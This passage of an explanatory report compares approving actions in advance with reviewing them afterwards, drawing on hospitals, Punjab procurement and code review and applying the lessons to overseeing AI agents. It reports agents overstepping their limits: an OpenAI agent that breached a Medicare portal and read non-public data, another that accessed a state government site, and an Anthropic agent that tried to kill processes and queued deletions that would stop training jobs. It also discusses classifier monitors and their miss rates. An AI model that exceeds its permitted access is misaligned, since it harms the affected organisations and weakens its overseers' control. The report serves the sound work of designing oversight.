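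The direct damage seems to have been small. The agent read some internal files and settings, retrieved non-public statistics, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The bigger problem was that the delay left a serious weakness in the website for 88 days after the agent found it. Anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it, and finding the intrusion months later would not undo what the intruder had read.

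OpenAI then extended its search back to November 2025. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) puts the records at 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI estimated that one person reading nonstop would need about 66 million years to finish, according to the Chinese news report *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (IT之家, 2026). So OpenAI uses AI to screen the records, focusing on cases where a model accessed or changed a website or handled passwords and other credentials.

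Random sampling would have been impractical here. If there were ten breaches among two billion runs, reviewers would have to examine about a quarter of the runs to have a 95% chance of including even one breach. A targeted search is far more practical, but it can still be slow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June and viewed historical bushfire data that was not public. OpenAI did not discover this until 29 September, at least 91 days later, although this time it told the state government within a few days.

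In the Medicare case, before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the Institute of Health and Welfare. An automatic alert about that attempt, or a rule that stopped the run, might have prevented the breach. OpenAI's security team read the record after the breach, when the failed attempt could only help explain what had happened.

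## Direct comparisons of prior approval and later review in other fields

Nobody can say whether OpenAI's staff would have stopped the Medicare breach if the agent had needed their approval first. But organisations in a few other fields have tried both kinds of review on the same kind of decision: hospitals with antibiotics, the Pakistani province of Punjab with office supplies, and software projects with code changes. The results depend partly on how well reviewers judge before and after the action, and also on how long approval takes, whether people act differently when they expect a check, and what the approver stands to gain.

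### Antibiotics on the first day and the third

Doctors often prescribe an antibiotic before they know which bacterium, if any, is making a patient ill. Needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria to spread, so many hospitals have specialists check prescriptions. With prior approval, the doctor needs a specialist's permission before using certain drugs. With later review, the doctor starts the drug and a specialist then recommends keeping, changing or stopping it. The commentary *Prior Authorization Versus Prospective Audit With Provider Feedback* notes that both methods have reduced antibiotic use, but nobody has established which is more effective.

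One crossover trial compared prior approval with later review on four medical teams. Two teams worked under prior approval and two under later review for four months, then they swapped methods for another four. Each method covered about 2,700 patients, of whom just over a quarter received antibiotics. Specialists judged whether each patient's treatment followed the guidelines.

| | Treatment against guidelines on day 1 | Treatment against guidelines on day 3 |
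|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| Later review | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval gave much better results on day 1, before the later reviewers had done much. By day 3 later review was slightly ahead, though the gap of five percentage points could partly be chance. Treatment under prior approval had got worse by then, probably because the right treatment changes as test results arrive. A drug that was a sensible precaution on Monday can be unnecessary by Wednesday, and the original approval doesn't prompt the doctor to reconsider it.

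The trial also measured days of therapy, counting each antibiotic a patient received on a given day as one. The median was 8 per 1,000 patient-days under approval and 6 under later review. Among teams that started with later review, antibiotic use fell steadily, then stayed level after they switched to approval. Among teams that started with approval, use changed little until they switched to later review, when it also fell.

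By day 3, the specialists had more information and were deciding whether to continue a drug instead of whether to start it, so these results don't show that specialists judge better at that point.

### A hospital that stopped asking for approval

Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, found what looks like the opposite at a University of Pennsylvania hospital. The hospital relied on prior approval until June 2009, then lifted the restrictions on many antibiotics and had specialists review the use of three drugs after doctors had prescribed them. The study followed 55,336 patients over the two years before the change and the two years after.

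Under prior approval, total antibiotic use fell by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days every month. Mehta and colleagues report an increase of 9.65 a month after the switch. If that figure is the change in the trend, as is common in such analyses, antibiotic use levelled off rather than rose. Either way, the switch did not produce the improvement seen in the crossover trial.

The hospital changed both the timing and the scope of its checks, replacing prior approval of many drugs with later review of three. The crossover trial, by contrast, included patients on any antibiotic. But narrower coverage can't explain all of the increase in use, because use of two of the three reviewed drugs also rose. Patients stayed in hospital longer after the change, so they may have been sicker, and the study had no comparison hospital that kept prior approval.

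An approver can refuse an action, while a later reviewer often only gives advice. *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback* (Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors at a Canadian hospital fully accepted the reviewer's recommendation for 598 of 731 prescriptions (82%), and were more likely to accept it from a physician. A later reviewer's good judgment therefore has less effect if nobody has to act on it, and who does the review can matter as much as when it happens.

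Approval also needs someone to answer requests whenever they come, whereas a reviewer can work through a list once a day or less often. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, found that strict prior approval was not feasible in the four hospitals they studied. They instead tested a looser version, in which a pharmacist had to approve a drug's continued use after the first dose. In the study's other arm, a pharmacist reviewed the prescription after 72 hours (Medical Xpress, *PostRx antimicrobial stewardship feasible in community hospitals*, 2019).

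This trial comes closer to changing only the timing of the check, because pharmacists did both reviews and neither delayed the first dose. Pharmacists found more inappropriate treatment at the 72-hour review than at the earlier one, and the later review reduced antibiotic use. Some of that treatment may have been reasonable at first and become inappropriate as results came in, so the higher count doesn't mean that pharmacists missed it earlier. The trial covered 2,692 patients but did not assign treatment at random.

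Removing approval does not always lead to a large increase in use. Calgary's hospitals stopped requiring approval for restricted antibiotics in May 2022. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* reports that use of those drugs rose over the next eight months, but not by a statistically significant amount. When specialists later spent a month reviewing patients on the drugs, they found that 9.8% needed a change, so most prescriptions were apparently acceptable without prior approval.

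### Learning from review, or just expecting it

*Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* gives some evidence that later review improves prescribing by making doctors more careful while someone is checking, rather than by teaching them better habits. Specialists at a large university hospital spent six months reviewing prescriptions for carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics, and discussing them with doctors at the bedside. The rate of inappropriate prescriptions fell by 11% in the first month and jumped by 14.9% as soon as the reviews stopped. Doctors who had learned better habits should have kept at least some of them, so the improvement probably depended on having the specialists there.

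The teams in the crossover trial kept their lower antibiotic use after later review ended, but they then moved to prior approval, which may have kept them careful. Requiring approval can deter a doctor from prescribing a drug even if the approver never refuses, because telephoning a specialist is a nuisance and another drug may be adequate.

Unlike a doctor, an AI agent won't become more careful because of a review unless someone uses the findings to change its instructions, permissions or training. But the people who deploy the agent may respond to the prospect of a review, for instance by giving it less access.

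Review can also make the person under review less careful. In *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, Jenkins and Tamma (2021) object that prior approval and later review both make the reviewing specialists responsible for good prescribing, when the prescribing doctor should be.

Many hospitals combine prior approval with later review of antibiotic prescriptions. In a US survey of children's hospitals, *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, only three programmes relied mainly on prior approval, while 32 relied mainly on later review and 25 on a mixture. Of the 32 that relied mainly on later review, 86% still required prior approval for carbapenems.

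### What the approver hears on the telephone

An approver often knows only what the person asking for permission reports. Linkin, Paris and colleagues (2006), in *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, compared what doctors said in approval calls with their patients' medical records. In 39% of calls (95% confidence interval 31% to 48%), the doctor misreported at least one clinically important kind of information, such as which antibiotics the patient was already taking.

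In *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007), Linkin, Fishman and colleagues then tested whether these errors led to bad advice. A panel of experts read case summaries based on the medical records and rated the specialists' advice. The panel agreed on 163 of 200 calls. The odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given inaccurate information, and 7.5 times as high when the error concerned laboratory findings about bacteria. If accurate calls led to bad advice 20% of the time, for example, inaccurate calls would lead to it about 35% of the time, and calls with a laboratory error about 65% of the time.

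The approvers' skill was only part of the problem, since even an approver with perfect judgment would give bad advice if the patient's description were inaccurate. Someone who approves an agent's actions faces a similar problem when the approval prompt relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Hossain and colleagues found that checking a log of the agent's actions helps, but this slows the decision.

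Both Linkin studies come from the University of Pennsylvania, where antibiotic use later fell steadily under prior approval. Approval can apparently reduce use even when approvers often get inaccurate information, perhaps because having to call deters prescribers.

The antibiotic studies apply poorly to an agent that acts in seconds, because a course of antibiotics does its good and harm over days. If a doctor prescribes an unnecessary ten-day course and a reviewer stops it after three days, the patient avoids 70% of the drug. An agent that deletes a folder finishes long before anyone reviews the action. The studies would apply better to an agent that starts an advertising campaign with a daily budget, because a review on the third day could still save most of the money, and the first results would help the reviewer decide.

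Waiting for approval can also do harm. US health insurers often require their approval before they pay for a treatment. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review of 25 studies of this practice. The review linked it to delayed care, worsening illness, preventable hospital stays and lower rates of disease-free survival among cancer patients. Unlike hospital specialists, insurers have a financial interest in refusing, so these results are weak evidence about the specialists' judgment.

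### Buying pens and paper in Punjab

The best experiment on the approver's incentives comes from government purchasing. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes work with the government of Punjab and about 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices. An official chose a supplier, received the goods and sent the paperwork to the local office of the Accountant General, which had to approve it before the supplier got paid. The monitors there could demand more documents, and their power came mainly from being able to delay payment.

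Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned the purchasing officers to four groups. One group got more authority, one got bonuses for value for money, one got both and one got neither. Officers with more authority received about $1,000 in cash to spend without the monitor's approval. For other purchases, they received an official list of the documents a monitor could lawfully require. All spending remained subject to an audit after the financial year ended, so the experiment varied the amount of prior approval while keeping the later audit the same.

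To compare prices fairly, the researchers recorded the features of each item in more than 21,000 purchases of 25 ordinary goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products. Officers with more authority paid 9% less on average for goods of the same quality. Officers who were offered only bonuses paid 3% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

More authority cut prices by up to 20% where monitors delayed approval most, and had no effect where they approved promptly. Bandiera and colleagues measured delay by the share of purchases each monitor approved at the very end of the financial year. Suppliers who expect to wait for their money may charge more, and a corrupt monitor can hold up payment to get a bribe, but this measure can't separate slow monitors from corrupt ones.

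Bandiera and colleagues use a simple model to show when approval is worthwhile. In it, a good officer or monitor acts in the public's interest, while a bad one is corrupt or lazy. They illustrate the model with invented prices, where 100 is the least a supplier will accept.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

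If a share p of officers and a share q of monitors are bad, removing approval changes the average price by

10 × p(1 − q) − 35 × (1 − p)q − 15 × pq

The first term is what the government loses when good monitors no longer restrain bad officers, and the other two are what it saves by removing bad monitors. If half the officers are bad, approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad. At least with these prices, monitors therefore have to be much more reliable than officers to be worth having.

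The experiment doesn't measure how well monitors could tell a good purchase from a wasteful one. Their approval came after delivery, too late to stop the purchase. Officers also said that incomplete paperwork would hurt their careers more often than overpaying would, so they had more reason to satisfy the monitor than to find a good price. Officers under slow monitors spent more time on purchasing when they were given more authority, which by a rough calculation explains 62% of the fall in prices. This supports Jenkins and Tamma's point about leaving responsibility with the person who makes the decision.

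VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes from the experiment that approval of this kind probably does more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. That conclusion applies better to governments with slow or corrupt monitors than to people overseeing AI agents. An agent's user has no reason to delay its work for a bribe, and is more likely to approve too quickly. A company's compliance officer might behave more like the monitors in Punjab, because the officer loses little by delaying an agent's request but could be fired for approving a harmful one.

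The $1,000 allowance is easier to copy, since a company could let an agent make small purchases up to a fixed total and check them later. But the officers faced punishment if an audit found they had stolen the money, and a faulty agent could spend the whole allowance in a minute.

### Code reviewed before or after it joins the project

Programmers who share a codebase can review a change before adding, or "committing", it to the shared copy (review-then-commit) or soon afterwards (commit-then-review). *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) examined the policies of 25 open-source projects. Nine of the projects it lists allowed commit-then-review, and all nine also used review-then-commit.

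Projects that allow people to commit changes before review usually reserve the privilege for trusted developers, and other contributors have to wait for a review. Mozilla and MySQL required two reviewers to examine every change before it was committed, including those by core developers. In projects with a shared codebase, any core developer could veto a change, which blocked it or, if it had already been committed, removed it.

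If nobody reviews a change, ordinary review-then-commit keeps it out of the code, while commit-then-review leaves it in, and a busy project may not notice that nobody has read it. Apache and Subversion also used a compromise called lazy review-then-commit, in which a core developer posts a change and treats silence by a deadline as approval. An agent's permission prompt could likewise either wait for an answer or treat silence as approval, but automatic approval after ten minutes would offer little protection while the user was asleep.

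*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) used archived emails and code records to study prior approval and later review at Apache. The 2014 study added five more projects and found that experts reviewed small changes in areas they knew and gave prompt feedback. Small, self-contained changes make later review easier because they are easier to understand and remove.

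Such archives can't show which timing leads to better judgment. Trusted developers are the ones who commit before review, so their changes may contain fewer mistakes regardless of when someone reviews them. The archives also don't record how many defects reviewers missed. Rigby and colleagues counted the issues that reviewers raised, including false positives and questions, and excluded changes that drew no response.

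*Comparing Pre Commit Reviews and Post Commit Reviews Using Process Simulation* (Baum, Kortum and colleagues, 2017) used simulated software teams to compare reviewing code before and after it is shared with the team. Reviewing first keeps defects away from colleagues, but they have to wait longer to use finished work. The better choice depended on the circumstances, and in many situations the difference was too small to matter in practice.

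The simulation is weak evidence for any particular team. A user called Tobias B., who appears to be Baum, wrote in a comment on Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *Review before or after code commit, which is better?* that the researchers could check the model against real data only to a very limited degree. They had no measurements from real projects for many of its inputs. Several practitioners looked at the model instead, and two reviewed it in detail.

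Code review is the closest of these comparisons to the work of coding agents, because developers can keep an agent's changes in a separate copy until someone has read them, and can usually reverse a change after committing it. Reversal gets harder once later work depends on the change, which can happen within minutes if the agent keeps building on its own code. Reversal may also come too late if the faulty code has already deleted a customer's data.

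## Which decisions to make live

Hospitals, government offices and software projects got different results from prior approval because their stakes, delays and chances of reversal differed. An organisation can estimate all three and use a simple calculation to decide which of an agent's actions need live approval.

### What each kind of review is worth

Suppose a share p of some kind of action is harmful, and each harmful action does H dollars of damage. A live reviewer catches a share h₁ of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f₁ of the acceptable ones. Each wrong block costs B, and each decision costs c₁ in reading and waiting time. On average, live approval of one action is worth

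p × h₁ × H − (1 − p) × f₁ × B − c₁

A later reviewer checks a share q of the actions, at a cost of c₂ each. This reviewer catches a share h₂ of the harmful actions examined, and someone can then undo R, the recoverable share of the harm. If f₂ is the later reviewer's false-alarm rate and A is the cost of investigating a false alarm, later review is worth

q × [p × h₂ × R × H − (1 − p) × f₂ × A − c₂]

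In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve or block each action caught 59.6% of harmful actions, wrongly blocked 5.9% of harmless ones and took eight seconds per prompt. If a reviewer performs the same way, 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful, time is worth $60 an hour and each wrong block wastes five minutes, approval costs about 43 cents per action. It then saves money only if a harmful action does more than about $143 of damage. Wrong blocks account for more than two thirds of the cost, so approval can be expensive even when the reviewer reads quickly.

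Ignoring these costs, live approval prevents more harm than later review when h₁ is greater than q × h₂ × R. Suppose a live reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and a later reviewer checks everything and catches 39%, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Live approval then prevents more harm only when R is below about 35%. This comparison is only illustrative, because the testers judged dangerous commands and the participants looked for hidden defects in code. If the live reviewer instead caught 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, live approval would prevent more harm even if all the harm were recoverable.

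An organisation can also use both kinds of review. If the two reviewers miss actions independently, together they prevent a share h₁ + (1 − h₁) × q × h₂ × R of the harm. With the testers' hit rate and R at 35%, either review alone prevents about 14% and both together prevent 25%. They will prevent less if they tend to miss the same actions.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared live review with review after the fact on the same failures, using AI models as the reviewers. Small AI agents did simulated office work for an online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries. In the after-the-fact version, a reviewing model read the whole record of each of 62 failed runs, knowing that the run had failed, and could replace one action. The researchers then returned the simulation to that point and let the agent continue. In the live version, the model saw each irreversible action, including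 refunds and emails, before it ran and could replace one of them, but didn't know whether the run would fail. The scores below show how many percentage points the replacement added to the agent's success rate, compared with restarting from the same point with the original action.

| Reviewing model | Later review | Live review | Live review prevents more if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 97% |
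| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | any value |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It matters because the later reviewers could rewind the simulation completely, as if R were 100%, whereas a real company can't unsend an email. Only GPT-6.1 Sol gained a statistically clear advantage from knowing that a run had failed. When reviewing live, that model often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. A reviewer who explains failures well may therefore be a poor choice for live approval.

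The models wrongly intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed. But 62 of the 87 runs in the live test were going to fail, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. People may also behave differently from these models.

### Prompts, delays and missing facts

An extra prompt takes time to read and can also lower the hit rate h₁ on later prompts. Suppose a session includes one action with a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. If 50 prompts cut the hit rate from 17% to 5%, as the figures for Anthropic's testers suggest, asking for approval of that action prevents $17 of expected damage before those prompts and $5 after them. The 50 prompts would therefore add $12 of expected damage, or 24 cents each, while eight seconds of reading costs 13 cents per prompt. This assumes that the prompts caused the whole decline, which the experiment could not establish.

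Waiting for an answer is less of a problem if the agent has something else to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that send questions to one person who is only sometimes available. They accounted separately for the burden of interrupting the person, the effort of answering and the delay to each task. In their model, an agent with other work can be better off asking sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. They also proved that no policy that looks at each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer next. Their model covers requests for missing information and assumes the person always answers correctly, so it helps to estimate c₁ but not h₁. Nannini and colleagues likewise suggest pausing only the steps that depend on a held action, so that an agent waiting for permission to make one payment can still prepare the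 others.

The recoverable share, R, falls with delay, but at very different speeds for different actions. An advertising campaign spends its daily budget steadily, a message in Gmail's trash is fully recoverable for 30 days, and a secret emailed to a stranger is lost almost at once. A weekly review would be soon enough to restore the deleted message but too late to protect the secret, and up to a week's advertising budget would already be spent.

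Some mistakes can't be recognized when the action is taken because they depend on later events. For example, an agent might delete a message in January that becomes valuable in a dispute in March. Here h₁ is close to zero however carefully the reviewer reads, and keeping deleted messages for longer would help more than adding another approval prompt.

### Five actions compared

The estimates below are invented to show how the calculation works. Time costs $1 a minute, reviewers wrongly flag 2% of acceptable actions, and each wrong flag costs $5. Live approval and later review take the same time, and the later reviewer checks every action.

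| Action | Possible harm | Review time | Live hit rate (h₁) | Harm undone later (h₂ × R) | Value of live approval | Value of later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 1 in 10,000 chance of $1,000 | 10 seconds | 50% | 0% | −$0.22 | −$0.27 |
| Delete a production database | 1 in 100 chance of $100,000 | 5 minutes | 50% | 10% | $495 | $95 |
| Send an email to a customer | 1 in 200 chance of $400 | 30 seconds | 50% | 5% | $0.40 | −$0.50 |
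| Pay an invoice | 1 in 200 chance of $2,000 | 1 minute | 50% | 20% | $3.90 | $0.90 |
| Make 60 small edits | 1 in 20 chance of $2,000 in total | 10 minutes in total | 5% | 45% | −$11 | $35 |

Reading an ordinary file is not worth reviewing, either live or afterward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar rule of thumb, which classes reading files as reversible and generally not in need of approval, while deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always need it. But reading is not always reversible, since nobody can take back a password once an agent has read it and passed it on. A standing rule that keeps the agent out of password files would protect them better than an approval prompt.

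Deleting a production database is a strong case for live approval because the database holds data that a working service needs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks only after an irreversible action, it notifies someone without giving them control. Staff will almost certainly notice that the database has gone, so h₂ is near 100% and the value of later review depends on whether they can restore it. The table's figures are for a case where they can recover only 10% of the loss. If a well-tested backup let them recover 90%, later review would be worth $895, more than live approval alone. Adding live approval would still be worth about $45 per deletion, so the company should have both.

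Other deletions may not be worth a prompt. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) describes an agent clearing generated files from a downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Pochampally treats permanent deletion as a reason to be more careful, but if the computer can make the thumbnail again in a second, H is close to zero and asking would waste the user's time.

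Live approval of a routine email is barely worth the reviewer's time. With the figures in the table, the reviewer has to catch at least 30% of harmful emails to justify it, and someone who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would catch fewer. An email with an attachment for someone outside the company could do far more harm, so approval is worthwhile if the prompt shows what the reviewer needs to know, which the request to send report.csv did not.

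An invoice can usually wait until its due date with almost no downside. The agent can prepare a week's payments as staged actions, and someone can compare them with orders and delivery records in one sitting, starting with new payees and changed bank details. The reviewer then has much of the information that would be available in a later review, but sees it before the company sends any money.

A series of edits can do harm even when no single edit does. Suppose an agent loosens a company's refund policy over 60 edits, changing a few words at a time. Each edit would look reasonable to the person approving it, but someone comparing the final policy with the original could see that customers can now claim refunds with no time limit. The agent should make the edits in a separate copy, and a person should review the combined change before anyone relies on it.

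Waiting until the end has a cost of its own if later edits build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model of this problem. Let a be the share of actions an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and e the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread. A form of the model that matches its published solution gives an average cost per action of

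(1 − a) × c + a × e × (1 + k × a)

where k measures how quickly errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when e is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, some review can pay even when e is smaller than c, and the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − e) ÷ (2 × k × e), as long as that is no more than 1. In an example where e is a third of c, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. For the refund policy, this would favour a few checkpoints along the way over 60 prompts or a single review at the end. The model assumes that review removes all the harm, though, so it makes review look better than it is.

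Nobody can do these calculations for every action as it comes up, so an organisation has to sort actions into types in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, which correspond to R and H. The software should also take h₁ into account, because a person's approval is of little use if they can't judge the action from the prompt.

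People will also disagree about what counts as harmful. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios by whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. A single list of actions that need approval will therefore seem too strict to some users and too loose to others.

### Who should make the live decisions

Once an organisation has chosen which actions to check live, it has to decide whether people or software should check them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people should, because reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors and tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions the agent might take. Some of those actions are costly or irreversible, so people need to assess them while the agent works.

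This argument gives a good reason to check irreversible actions before they happen, but software could do some of that checking. People miss many faults in finished work, but they also miss many bad actions during live approval. The paper acknowledges that people supervise agents badly, and warns of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired users, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

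The paper argues that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users have to authorise an agent's actions rather than evaluate search results, and agents are improving too quickly for users to keep up. That seems right for now, though nobody has followed the same supervisors for long enough to be sure. The paper recommends explicit checks before consequential steps, automatic checks of anything that needs no human judgment, and review of related actions as a batch.

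The main evidence for giving most live decisions to software is Anthropic's experiment, in which its classifier far outperformed the testers. Anthropic also describes an incident at the company in which its agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, which suggests that the classifier had learned more than a fixed list of known attacks.

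Software is worse at judging actions when the danger depends on what the user meant, and it can repeat the same mistake for every user. Anthropic's system falls back on manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Wrongly allowing an action does not trigger this fallback.

A separate classifier is still safer than letting the agent decide when to ask. Pochampally tested ten models on the same scenarios, first asking them to judge a proposed action and then giving them the task and simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was doing the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they followed it almost perfectly. Organisations should therefore write down which actions need approval. They should also have separate software enforce the rule,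 because an agent can lose its instructions, as Yue's agent did when it lost an instruction to wait.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This makes sense if the reviewer gets few prompts and reads them properly. Suppose one production change in 1,000 would do $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $1,000 per change. A classifier that blocks 89% of the dangerous changes, the rate in the experiment, reduces that loss to $110. A reviewer who catches 5% of the rest, as the testers did, saves less than $6. A reviewer who knows the system and catches half saves $55, and five minutes of that person's time costs $5 at the rate used earlier.

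Nannini and colleagues suggest that agents may need real-time, continuous and retrospective oversight together. Organisations need later review to find out how often the classifier fails, because a harmful action that it allows triggers no warning. But a second review takes time, and people may check less carefully if they expect someone else to check again. An organisation therefore needs both live and later review, and should use both for actions such as deleting a production database. Most actions don't need both, and some, such as reading a project file, need neither.

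### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that deal directly with the timing of human oversight, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen job applications as high-risk, while agents that write code or process invoices usually are not. Article 14 therefore does not cover most of the agents that people use for email and programming.

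The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily
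- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. An organisation that could only read logs the next day would probably not comply, because nobody could interrupt the system while it ran. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each action, and live monitoring with a working stop button could be enough for some systems. It also provides for people to reverse an output, which allows for later review. It sets no minimum hit rate or maximum response time.

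Article 14 does require approval in advance for one kind of decision. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Two reviewers who each wrongly accept 20% of false matches would together accept only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but they may well make the same mistake when looking at the same blurred photograph.

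None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

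## Interfaces that help live decisions and later review

Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret an AI system's output correctly, which is hard if they see only a shell command or a very long log. Researchers have tried many ways of presenting an agent's work, but they often measure how much reviewers like a design or how quickly reviewers finish, and both can improve without reviewers catching more bad actions. For live decisions, the best evidence supports showing what an action will do. Tools for later review have so far made people faster and more confident, but hardly better at finding errors.

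### What a plan leaves out

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. In an experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, overseeing an agent through its plan led to fewer problematic actions.

But a plan can't show what the agent will do when it meets something unexpected. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose plan people can edit before it starts. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent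 also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which only two people noticed.

A plan to "find the prices and calculate the saving" would have looked fine to anyone approving it, because the agent made these assumptions later, when it reached a missing price or an unticked box. Asking the user about each one would again create too many prompts, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest finding ways to make users aware of assumptions too minor to justify an interruption.

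Several participants also changed the task after seeing partial results, for instance by adding dishes once they had seen a restaurant's menu. When the agent revised its plan, some wanted to see exactly what had changed. Seeing the changes would make a second approval quicker, but only if the agent announces them.

### Showing what an action will do

In the experiment where a full log helped people catch more unsafe requests, Hossain and colleagues also tested two other screens. They gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different amount of information.

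| What the volunteers saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, original instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 seconds |

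In the report.csv example, the last screen quoted the user's instruction to send summary totals only. The text just above the buttons read, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and stated that the agent would send it to the auditor. It linked to the log steps that supported this. The reviewer still had to judge whether sending the file would break the instruction, because the screen didn't state that it would.

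People who saw the consequence were better than those who saw the log at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and they were also readier to refuse. At the log group's 12.5% false-alarm rate, their higher d' would have given them a hit rate of about 73%. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. After adjustment for the person and the scenario, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger, so the case for giving reviewers the relevant facts is stronger than the case for any particular layout.

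The consequence screen did no better than the log when the danger depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The statements in this experiment were always correct, but a working product would need software to write them. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest. The same software can also block actions, which cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. When a rule is as clear as "summary totals only", blocking may work better than explaining the danger to a person who might still approve the action.

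Translating technical actions into plain words can introduce errors too. Yan tested a language model that labels software tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete something. On 100 tools it had not seen, many of them deliberately difficult, its main label matched the one people chose 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. The model also labels the tool rather than the particular request, so it would describe deleting a thumbnail and deleting a year's accounts in the same way.

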